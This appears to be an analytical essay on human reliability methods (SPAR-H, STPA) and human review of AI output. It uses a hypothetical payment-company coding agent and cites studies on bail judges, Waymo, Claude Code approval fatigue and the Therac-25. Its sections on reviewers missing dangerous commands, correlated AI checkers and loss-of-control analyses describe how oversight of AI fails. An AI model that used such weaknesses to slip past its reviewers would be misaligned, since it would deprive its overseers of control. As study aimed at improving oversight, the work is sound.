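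In the International HRA Empirical Study, which Forester, Dang and colleagues describe, teams of analysts used several methods to predict how operating crews would perform in accident scenarios. The crews then went through the scenarios in a nuclear plant simulator at Halden in Norway. This is a much better test than asking experts whether a number looks reasonable, but 14 crews provide little information about small probabilities. If the true error probability for a task were 0.01, all 14 would succeed 87% of the time, and if it were 0.001 they would succeed almost always. Researchers can use an experiment of that size to check whether analysts correctly identified the difficult tasks and the reasons for the difficulty, but they can hardly tell whether an estimate of 0.01 is accurate or ten times too high.

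More data may help. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) describes HuREX, a framework for collecting human reliability data from nuclear simulators and events and estimating error probabilities from them, but those probabilities will still be for nuclear operators. Alarms alert a nuclear crew to an abnormal event, whereas a payment engineer has no alarm and 98% of the changes she reads are fine. None of the eight conditions covers how rare the faults are or how convincing the AI's explanation sounds. An analyst could count these under "complexity" or "work processes", but would then be applying multipliers based on alarms and general management to a different problem.

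Boring and Blackman advise analysts to compare their estimates with the plant's history and with what experts know about the task. The payment company could check whether about six harmful changes a week really reach customers. If its records show two a month, either the estimate is too high or most of the harm is going unnoticed. It seems reasonable to use 29% to compare possible designs and to see that time matters a great deal, but the team should replace it with a measured catch rate (the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop) as soon as it can.

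### Finding causes with STPA

SPAR-H analysts start from a failure that someone has already identified, whereas STPA is mainly a way of finding failures. Whaley and colleagues state that SPAR-H gives no guidance on how to find them.

The team first identifies the losses it will not accept, such as customers losing money or being unable to pay, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then rewrites each hazard as a constraint. For example, harmful code must not run in the payment service, and if it does, someone must find and remove it before customers lose money.

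Next the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what and the information each controller gets back. The manager sets targets for the engineers. The engineers approve or reject the agent's changes and can undo one that is already live. They see the code, the agent's summary, the test results and any error alerts. Customers who have been charged twice complain to the accounts department. The diagram shows no information passing from the accounts department to the engineers.

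The team then goes through each control action and asks when it would be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last step is to work out why somebody might do so. For the payment team, part of the result could look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Why an engineer might do it |
|---|---|
| Approves a change that charges some customers twice | The agent's summary calls it a fix for failed payments, and the display hides the middle of long files, including the line that makes the second charge |
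| Does not undo a harmful change that is already live | Complaints go to the accounts department, which repairs each customer's balance by hand |
| Approves a change before the 40-minute payment test has finished | The manager counts approvals per day, and unfinished tests make her look slow |
| Stops limiting a new change to a few customers before the weekly refunds have run | The screen shows no errors, but it doesn't report on refunds |

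The engineer in the top row may be rested, experienced and careful, and still contribute to harm. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA analysts look for the reasons for an operator's actions in poor feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures or instructions. They also expect accidents in which every component works correctly. For example, the payment display may hide the middle of long files exactly as its designer intended.

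The 29% figure includes none of this. The SPAR-H worksheet is more informative, because it shows that the analyst blamed time, complexity and work processes. But the estimate still depends on how well the analyst knows the work. She rated the display as nominal because nothing about it looked wrong. Once STPA has revealed the hidden lines, she might rate it as poor for long files. That would multiply the combined factor by ten and raise the estimate for harmful changes in those files from 29% to 80%.

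A weakness of STPA is that it doesn't rank the unsafe control actions it identifies. A large system can have hundreds, and some matter far more than others. The team can use the losses to help rank them by severity, but would still need some idea of frequency to choose between showing the hidden lines and hiring another engineer. Even a poor SPAR-H estimate could help, provided the choice stays the same when the analyst varies the doubtful ratings.

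### Applying STPA to work with AI

One published application concerns doctors who check an AI system's diagnoses. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) focused on how the doctor and the system work together, so they left out faults in the AI model and its data. They named five hazards and four losses, including harm to the patient and the wrong treatment. From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 ways those actions might come about, which they call loss scenarios. In one scenario, the system gives a technically correct explanation that doesn't fit how the doctor thinks about the case, so the doctor misunderstands it.

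The analysis covered both doctors who ignore a correct AI diagnosis and those who accept a wrong one. Both matter to a designer because a warning that makes doctors more suspicious could reduce the second problem and worsen the first. The analysis led to a prototype display with buttons for requesting an explanation, reminders to verify the diagnosis, and a score showing how well different explanations of the AI's output agree. When agreement is low, the display prompts the doctor to look more closely.

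The team calculated these scores for 40 images of moles and melanomas. For explanations that highlight parts of the image, they counted agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but the average was 0.13. The mean and variance they report imply that more than four-fifths of the images would score below that threshold. Their example of a useful warning scored 0.363, well above average. A doctor prompted that often would soon learn to ignore the prompts. The other type of explanation agreed more often, so a workable version may exist, but no doctors took part in the evaluation. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that explanations can agree about a wrong diagnosis.

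Their list of hazards shows another way STPA can go wrong. One hazard is that the doctor "relies too heavily" on the system, and the matching constraint is that the doctor must not. Strictly, the hazard is a misdiagnosed patient heading for surgery, and over-reliance is one possible cause. Listing over-reliance as a hazard makes the doctor's attitude the thing to control, which is close to the person approach that Reason criticised. The researchers' display partly corrects this by changing what the doctor sees. But their control structure includes the doctor and the machine and leaves out any manager who sets the number of cases per hour. An analyst who drew the payment team that way would miss the manager's targets.

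Other researchers have used STPA to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies actions with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to deal with, since AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. An engineer who takes ten minutes to decide to undo a change might be quick enough to deal with a double charge, but not if the agent has already made 50 further changes on top of the first. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match what the deployed model can do. If the model becomes too capable for them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The payment company would therefore need to repeat its analysis if it bought a more capable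 agent, even if the engineers' screen and instructions stayed the same.

### Whether either method can represent recovery

In SPAR-H, a person is someone who has a task and some chance of failing at it. Good conditions lower that chance, so the method does reflect skill, but only skill at the task the analyst defined. In STPA, a person is a controller who acts on the information available. That is a more sympathetic picture, and it gives the designer more to change. Neither picture includes much of what an engineer might do on her own initiative. (Nor does SPAR-H have a multiplier for someone who wants to cause harm.)

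Leveson also objects to relying on reliability because a system can do the same thing every time and still be dangerous. Her example is a gun, which is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded shopping centre, but more dangerous in the second. A payment engineer could likewise follow a checklist perfectly for a year and still approve every harmful refund change, because the checklist was written before the service offered refunds.

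Resilience engineers object to the idea of an error probability. Hollnagel and colleagues claim that the same everyday adjustments produce both successes and failures. If so, there is no separate process called "error" that could have a rate. Hollnagel had earlier worked on reliability methods, and published one called CREAM in 1998. According to Boring and Blackman, the SPAR-H developers matched their multiplier for good work processes to one in CREAM.

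Suppose the payment team's engineers only glance at the 400 changes to help pages and log messages, and miss four of the five harmful ones. Among the other 600 changes, they miss only two of the 15 harmful ones. In total they miss six of 20, much as SPAR-H predicted, but that total doesn't show how much better they do on the changes that move money. But a reliability analyst could address this by estimating the miss rate separately for each kind of change. The team can measure how often reviewers miss harmful code, whether or not "error" is a useful name for the cause.

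Human reliability analysis can account for what happens after a failure, although critics say that reliability analysis ignores it. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, make this criticism of most reliability assessments, but exempt a few techniques, such as those for systems that people repair. SPAR-H's nominal error probability of 0.01 is for a crew diagnosing a problem that has already begun, so the task is itself a recovery. The payment team could likewise add a second event to its analysis, in which someone notices the double charges and undoes the change. If that happened in time for half of the six changes that reviewers miss each week, three would still do harm.

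Such a calculation usually leaves out how long recovery takes. Suppose two teams with equally reliable reviewers each miss one change that double-charges 30 customers an hour. One team reverses it in ten minutes, after five customers have paid twice. The other takes eight hours, by which time 240 have. Paglioni and colleagues want engineers to base decisions on *resiliency*, in which they include anticipating trouble, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to it. They propose extending the mathematics of repairable systems to include these responses. They focus mainly on infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies, and they concede that there is no agreed measure of how well a system returns to normal.

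Time to recover would still be a useful measure for the payment team, but it captures only how quickly they return to the previous state, and sometimes that state is the problem. If the engineers undo the same kind of double charge in ten minutes every Friday, they score very well on it, but the agent still doesn't account for how the card network handles retries.

STPA includes recovery if the team lists "undo the change" as a control action and asks what could prevent it. Asking this would have led the team to the accounts department's complaints, which no calculation of reviewers' errors would include. But an analyst can only examine actions in the control structure, and the nurse's refusal to hand over instruments in the heart operation described earlier would probably not have been included.

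## Working out whether a human check makes the work safer

The reliability estimate for the payment team counted only the harmful changes that engineers miss. Engineers also block changes that would have done no harm, and the company needs both numbers to judge whether their review is worth having. The case for people as a resource depends mostly on the catch rate, c, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects or blocks. The case for people as a hazard depends mostly on the *false override rate*, w, which is the share of the AI's right outputs that she wrongly changes or blocks.

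### When review raises accuracy

Let a be the AI's accuracy. The AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer then leaves its output alone with probability 1 − w. It is wrong with probability 1 − a, and the reviewer then puts things right with probability c. Together they are right this often:

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Without a reviewer, accuracy is a. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw, that is, if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

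The payment company's agent is right 98% of the time. Suppose the team finds that its engineers catch 60% of harmful changes, below the 71% implied by the SPAR-H estimate, and block 1% of sound ones. Each week they stop 12 of the 20 harmful changes and block about ten of the 980 sound ones, so the share of changes handled correctly rises from 98% to 98.2%. Then the company buys a better agent, which is right 99.5% of the time. The same engineers now stop three of the five harmful changes and still block about ten sound ones, so the share handled correctly falls from 99.5% to 98.8%.

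Dividing both sides of the condition by w and by 1 − a gives a version that is easier to use:

c/w > a/(1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to block a harmful change than a sound one, which is 60 for this team. The right side is the odds that the agent is right, which are 49 to one at 98% accuracy and 199 to one at 99.5%. The team's 60 exceeds the odds at 98% but not at 99.5%. The break-even accuracy is about 98.4%.

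This assumes that c and w stay the same as the agent improves, which may not hold. A better agent's remaining faults could be harder to spot, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lower the catch rate further. But engineers who trust the agent more might also block fewer sound changes.

Accuracy also counts a double charge and a delayed wording fix as equally bad. If L is the loss from missing a harmful change and B is the loss from wrongly blocking a sound one, review prevents more loss than it causes when (1 − a)cL is greater than awB. With the better agent, that means L must be more than about 3.3 times B (199 divided by 60). The loss from charging hundreds of customers twice is easily that large, so the company could sensibly keep a review that lowers its accuracy.

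The threshold leaves out the engineers' time, which in this example matters far more than the blocked changes. Reviewing 1,000 changes takes 200 hours. If each wrongly blocked change adds an hour of work, with the old agent the company spends about 17 hours for each harmful change it stops, and with the new one about 70.

### Overrides that are only noise

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a week, 20 of them harmful, and an engineer blocks 5% of the harmful changes and 5% of the sound ones. She stops one harmful change and blocks 49 sound ones, so the share of changes handled correctly drops from 98% to 93.2%. Blocking 5% of changes at random would do as well, because her decisions are unrelated to whether the agent was right. If a harmful change does more than 49 times as much damage as blocking a sound one, the company would do better to block everything, and if it does less, to block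 nothing.

For the same reason, how often people override an AI doesn't show whether their overrides help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override it exactly when it is wrong, they are always right. If they override only correct recommendations, they are right a third of the time. If they override at random, they are right about 56% of the time, which is worse than always following the AI.

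Some of the best field evidence on this comes from bail judges in a large US city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

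A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with its ranking of the defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they could compare judges who released different shares of similar defendants and extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who released them all.

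On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for serious violence.

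Letting only the best judges override would require knowing who they are, and the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show this, even with about 600 cases each. A payment engineer sees about four harmful changes a week, so a few months of ordinary records would give little evidence of which of the five is the best reviewer.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that a person's override improves the decision. It is weaker evidence about reviewers in general, because these judges had little chance to get information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

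An earlier study of child-welfare hotlines is more encouraging. A software fault had shown some staff the wrong risk scores for the families in reported cases. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, presumably because they could see that the score didn't fit the caller's account or the family's records. Their overrides therefore carried some information, so c was greater than w. That alone doesn't show that they improved on the tool, because c/w must also exceed the odds that the tool is right.

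The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula may predict a person's weekly trip to the cinema very well, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes such "broken leg" cases as relatively uncommon. A payment engineer would face one if a colleague mentioned at lunch that the card network was changing its rules that night. The agent has no way of knowing this, so she has good reason to block a change that looks perfect.

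### Whether people and AI do better together

For several years the standard reference on this question was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two did alone. According to MIT Sloan's account, combinations were more promising for creating content and for tasks in which people outperformed the AI.

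The last finding fits the formula, because when the AI is weaker than the reviewer, the reviewer has many errors to correct and few right answers to overturn by mistake. But the experiments are dated, since they used systems far weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, it will be weaker than the reviewer in fewer jobs, though a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't can still help.

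More recent work suggests that people can be selective about an AI's advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct answer, and gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice 1.7% of the time. But when one system's answer matched their own wrong answer, they passed up the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

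### When the person and the AI miss the same cases

In that experiment, the teams treated the AI's agreement as confirmation. Designers make a similar mistake when they multiply a person's miss rate by an AI's without checking that the misses are independent.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* multiplies the rates for a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%, and gets a joint miss rate of 6%. If h and m are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the correct figure is:

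hm + r√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)]

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of faked legal evidence, gives some realistic correlations. People and four AI models judged 999 images. Whether people were right correlated only weakly with whether any one model was right (0.26 to 0.34), but the models correlated strongly with one another (0.66 to 0.84). With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate in the example is 11.5%, nearly twice the paper's figure. The AI still helps a good deal, because the person alone misses 20%.

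Adding a second AI would help much less. Two models that each miss 30% would together miss about 25% if their misses had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. These correlations come from judging images and could be quite different for code, but they are a reason for the payment company to be wary of having one language model approve another's work.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer uncritically to wrong outputs, but its calculations leave this out. They show the largest gain for a tired person on a night shift, who misses half the hazards alone but supposedly only 15% with the AI. That figure assumes that the person and the AI miss hazards independently, which is least plausible in this case because someone that tired is probably the most likely to accept whatever the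 AI suggests.

An AI's recommendation can also change decisions without giving anyone new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences a judge would face if her decision went wrong, perhaps because she could point to the recommendation afterwards. If so, a judge's agreement with the algorithm is weaker evidence than it seems that the recommendation was right.

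People who don't allow for overlap can even make the AI's answer worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap. Her expected loss is:

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

T is the sum of the precisions of what was known beforehand, her own evidence and the AI's evidence, τ_A. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. λ is the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, and is zero if they share nothing. If the three precisions are 1, 1 and 4, the AI alone has a loss of 0.2, and she and the AI together have a loss of 0.167 when there is no overlap. Once λ passes 0.15, which here means a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the AI does better without her.

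### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest current case for removing the human from a task. Crash rates per mile can show whether an automated car is safer because they include the crashes that the automation causes, which the share of crashes caused by human error leaves out.

The latest peer-reviewed figures come from researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. The researchers found significantly fewer injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had in the same places. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

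The US insurance industry's road safety institute has since checked the claim with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

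Teoh and colleagues note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. They also note that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that the results don't apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. These limits seem unlikely to overturn so large a difference. Replacing the average driver with Waymo's system has made driving safer on the streets studied.

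The studies don't compare the car with and without a human supervisor, but we can roughly estimate how reliable a supervisor would have to be to make it safer. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, a Waymo car has an injury crash about once every 3.6 million miles. A supervisor who prevented half of these crashes would prevent one about every seven million miles. If her mistaken interventions caused injury crashes more often than that, she would make the car less safe.

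Waymo's cars still ask people for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure can ask remote staff for help, which Waymo calls a confirmation check (Hoodline, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Waymo suspended the service that evening, Mission Local (2025) reported, and resumed it the next day.

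Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. The staff were there to help with cases that were hard for the software, and on an ordinary day those cases arrive one at a time. The power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at once for the same reason, so an arrangement that worked for single cars failed for the fleet. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

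A car waiting at a junction doesn't add to the crash rate, even if there is an ambulance behind it. The crash figures are therefore good evidence about driving but provide little evidence about how the cars handle a citywide emergency. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests during the next power cut, but it won't necessarily help in a different kind of emergency.

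### Choosing who checks what

The payment company could choose any of the four arrangements below. The figures are invented. They assume the original agent, which makes 20 harmful changes a week, and the team's overall catch rate of 60%. The engineers only glance at the 400 edits to help pages and log messages, and stop one of the five harmful changes among them. They stop 11 of the 15 among the other 600 edits.

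| Arrangement | Harmful changes that get through | Sound changes blocked | Engineers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineers review the 600 substantial changes | 9 | 6 | 180 |
| Engineers review every change | 8 | 10 | 200 |
| Engineers review every change, then an AI checks their approvals | 5 | 10 | 204 |

Skipping human review makes sense when the AI is right so often that reviewers would spoil more work than they saved, even after weighting each mistake by the harm it does, or when the AI's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. The edits that engineers only glance at come close to the first case. The agent is right on 395 of the 400, so sound edits outnumber harmful ones by 79 to one, while the engineers are only 20 times as likely to block a harmful edit as a sound one. Each week, reviewing these edits takes 20 hours, wrongly blocks about four sound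 ones and stops one harmful one. That isn't worthwhile if the harmful edit would have garbled a help page, but perhaps it is if an edit to a log message would have charged customers twice.

Reviewing selected cases is usually the most attractive arrangement, and how well it works depends on how the company selects them. A fixed rule, such as "anything that touches refunds", is predictable and easy to staff, but it will miss the harmful line in the log message. The company could instead have the agent flag whatever it is unsure about, much as Waymo's cars do. But the agent can be confidently wrong, and it may flag many cases at once.

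Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the better agent is right 99.9% of the time on 49 days out of 50, and 80% of the time on the other day, when the card network changes its rules. Its average is still 99.5%. At 200 changes a day, it produces about ten harmful changes over the 49 ordinary days and 40 on the bad day. Engineers who reviewed every change would stop six harmful changes and block 98 sound ones over the ordinary days. On the bad day, they would stop 24 harmful changes and block one or two sound ones.

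The company badly needs reviewers on one day in 50, but if it looked only at the average, it might conclude that it no longer needed them. Somebody has to recognise when that day comes, and the engineers have to be free to do the reviews. Reviewing 200 changes takes 40 hours, which is a full day's work for all five engineers. If the company had moved four of them to other jobs, the remaining engineer would need a week.

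Reviewing every case is worth the expense when a single miss could do serious harm, the reviewers know things the AI doesn't, and they have enough time to use that knowledge. If they don't have that time, the company may be paying for overrides like those the weaker bail judges made.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI checks the person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* favours this one because software doesn't get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine work. The paper cites a study of medical diagnosis in which AI support cut errors from 22% to 12%. In the payment example, the engineers miss eight harmful changes. An AI that catches 60% of all harmful changes would find about five of those eight if its misses were independent of the engineers' misses. The table uses three instead, because some changes are hard for both to catch. It also assumes that the engineers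 act on every correct warning.

False alarms can do more harm than the friction the paper describes. If the checking AI flags 2% of the sound changes that the engineers approve, they will get about 19 false alarms a week along with the three correct warnings. Rereading them takes only about four hours. But an engineer who finds that six out of seven warnings are wrong may well start to dismiss them without looking, and then the three harmful changes would get through as before.

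## Designing the review of AI output

A company that keeps its reviewers must also give them a manageable workload. At ten minutes each, 1,000 changes a week take 167 hours to review, or 33 hours for each of the five payment engineers, which leaves seven hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. If the agent's output doubles and the team stays the same size, each engineer must either review for 67 hours a week or spend only five minutes on each change. The second is far more likely, and it can happen without anyone deciding to review less carefully.

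### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the typical change was longer. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled.

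| Share of changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. The share of changes with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but because there were 3.1 times as many changes, the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

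Yet reverts, which cancel an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all changes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the lost review had been useless. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and chooses to cancel that change instead of patching it. In the payment company, where the accounts department repairs double charges by hand, the revert rate could stay at zero while customers lost money every week. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes grew faster than other changes, but couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

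Other projects show the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, where people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about eight percentage points less often than other changes. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78% said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common.

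### Why reviewers miss errors

Even an engineer with plenty of time would find this work hard. Only one change in 50 is harmful, so she may correctly approve dozens before she sees a harmful one. *Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to fail in such conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain this with psychology's common distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions rely on fast thinking, and people don't easily switch in the middle of a task to the slow thinking needed to catch an AI's mistake.

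People also become used to approving requests, a problem software companies call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long required users' permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most of the commands were presumably harmless, and even a perfect reviewer on the payment team would approve 98% of changes.

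To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may not be due to fatigue, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. But the testers missed so many of the dangerous commands that careful users would have to behave very differently for the requests to offer much protection.

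Automation bias means accepting a machine's output too readily, which includes missing what it fails to flag. It can occur without a long day or a long queue of work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

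A designer needs to know which of these problems a team has. Hiring a sixth engineer would give everyone more time to review each change, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from believing the agent's summary.

### How the Therac-25's confirmations lost their meaning

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Operators set the treatment field and the machine's angle by hand beside the patient, then typed the same values at a terminal outside the room. The computer compared the two sets of values and displayed "verified" if they matched. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the best-known investigation of the accidents, operators complained that the typing took too long. Before installing the first machine, the manufacturer, AECL, let them copy the values by pressing the return key instead. The screen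 still displayed "verified", even though comparing a value with a copy of itself can't reveal a mistake.

The machine's warnings had also come to mean little. It often paused and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number that the manual didn't explain, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P". One therapist reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had grown insensitive to the malfunctions, and that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

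In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, noticed, corrected it and pressed return through the other entries. The screen displayed "verified". She turned on the beam, and the machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose. She pressed "P", as she normally did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. Nobody could see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180.

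The operator had made a slip in the prescription and corrected it. If someone made such a correction quickly, one part of the software could miss it, and the machine's settings then contradicted each other. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the accident but did not reproduce the malfunction. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another of the operator's patients, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and together they found that her fast, practised editing had set off the fault.

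Leveson and Turner call the interface "a side issue", although they agree that AECL made the Therac-25 easier to use at the expense of safety. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but separate hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses. A clearer message might have kept the Tyler operator from pressing "P", but the beam had already struck the patient once by then. Where a bad approval can kill someone, the system needs safeguards beyond a better approval screen.

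### From approving to interrupting

Some people respond to constant requests by supervising differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. The notes also report that the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

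Anthropic emphasises that experienced users interrupt more often, while The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that the increase is small. Both readings fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but from a low base, and the agent ran without approval more than twice as often.

This could be a useful adaptation, in which people learn when the agent needs watching and stop wasting attention on the rest. It could also be advanced approval fatigue. We can't tell which from the figures, because they don't show whether people interrupted in time or what they failed to interrupt. Users whom the agent had failed badly may also have left long before their 750th session. Interrupting is also suited to work that someone is watching. A payment engineer can stop an agent she sees rewriting the wrong file, but not a double charge that begins overnight, after she has approved the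 change.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people make mistakes because they see the AI's answer first, it seems sensible to have them commit to their own answer beforehand. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians).

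Each physician classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with pictures of the sound waves and as many replays as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures also came from different recordings than the sounds, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong. A random half of the physicians saw the recommendation before listening. The others gave their own classification first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.

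The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not help. In the last block, those who had judged first were 52% accurate, and those who had seen the recommendation first were 65% accurate. These figures are also catch rates, because the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers. With 24 physicians in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap could be due to chance; a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it makes a benefit in that block unlikely.

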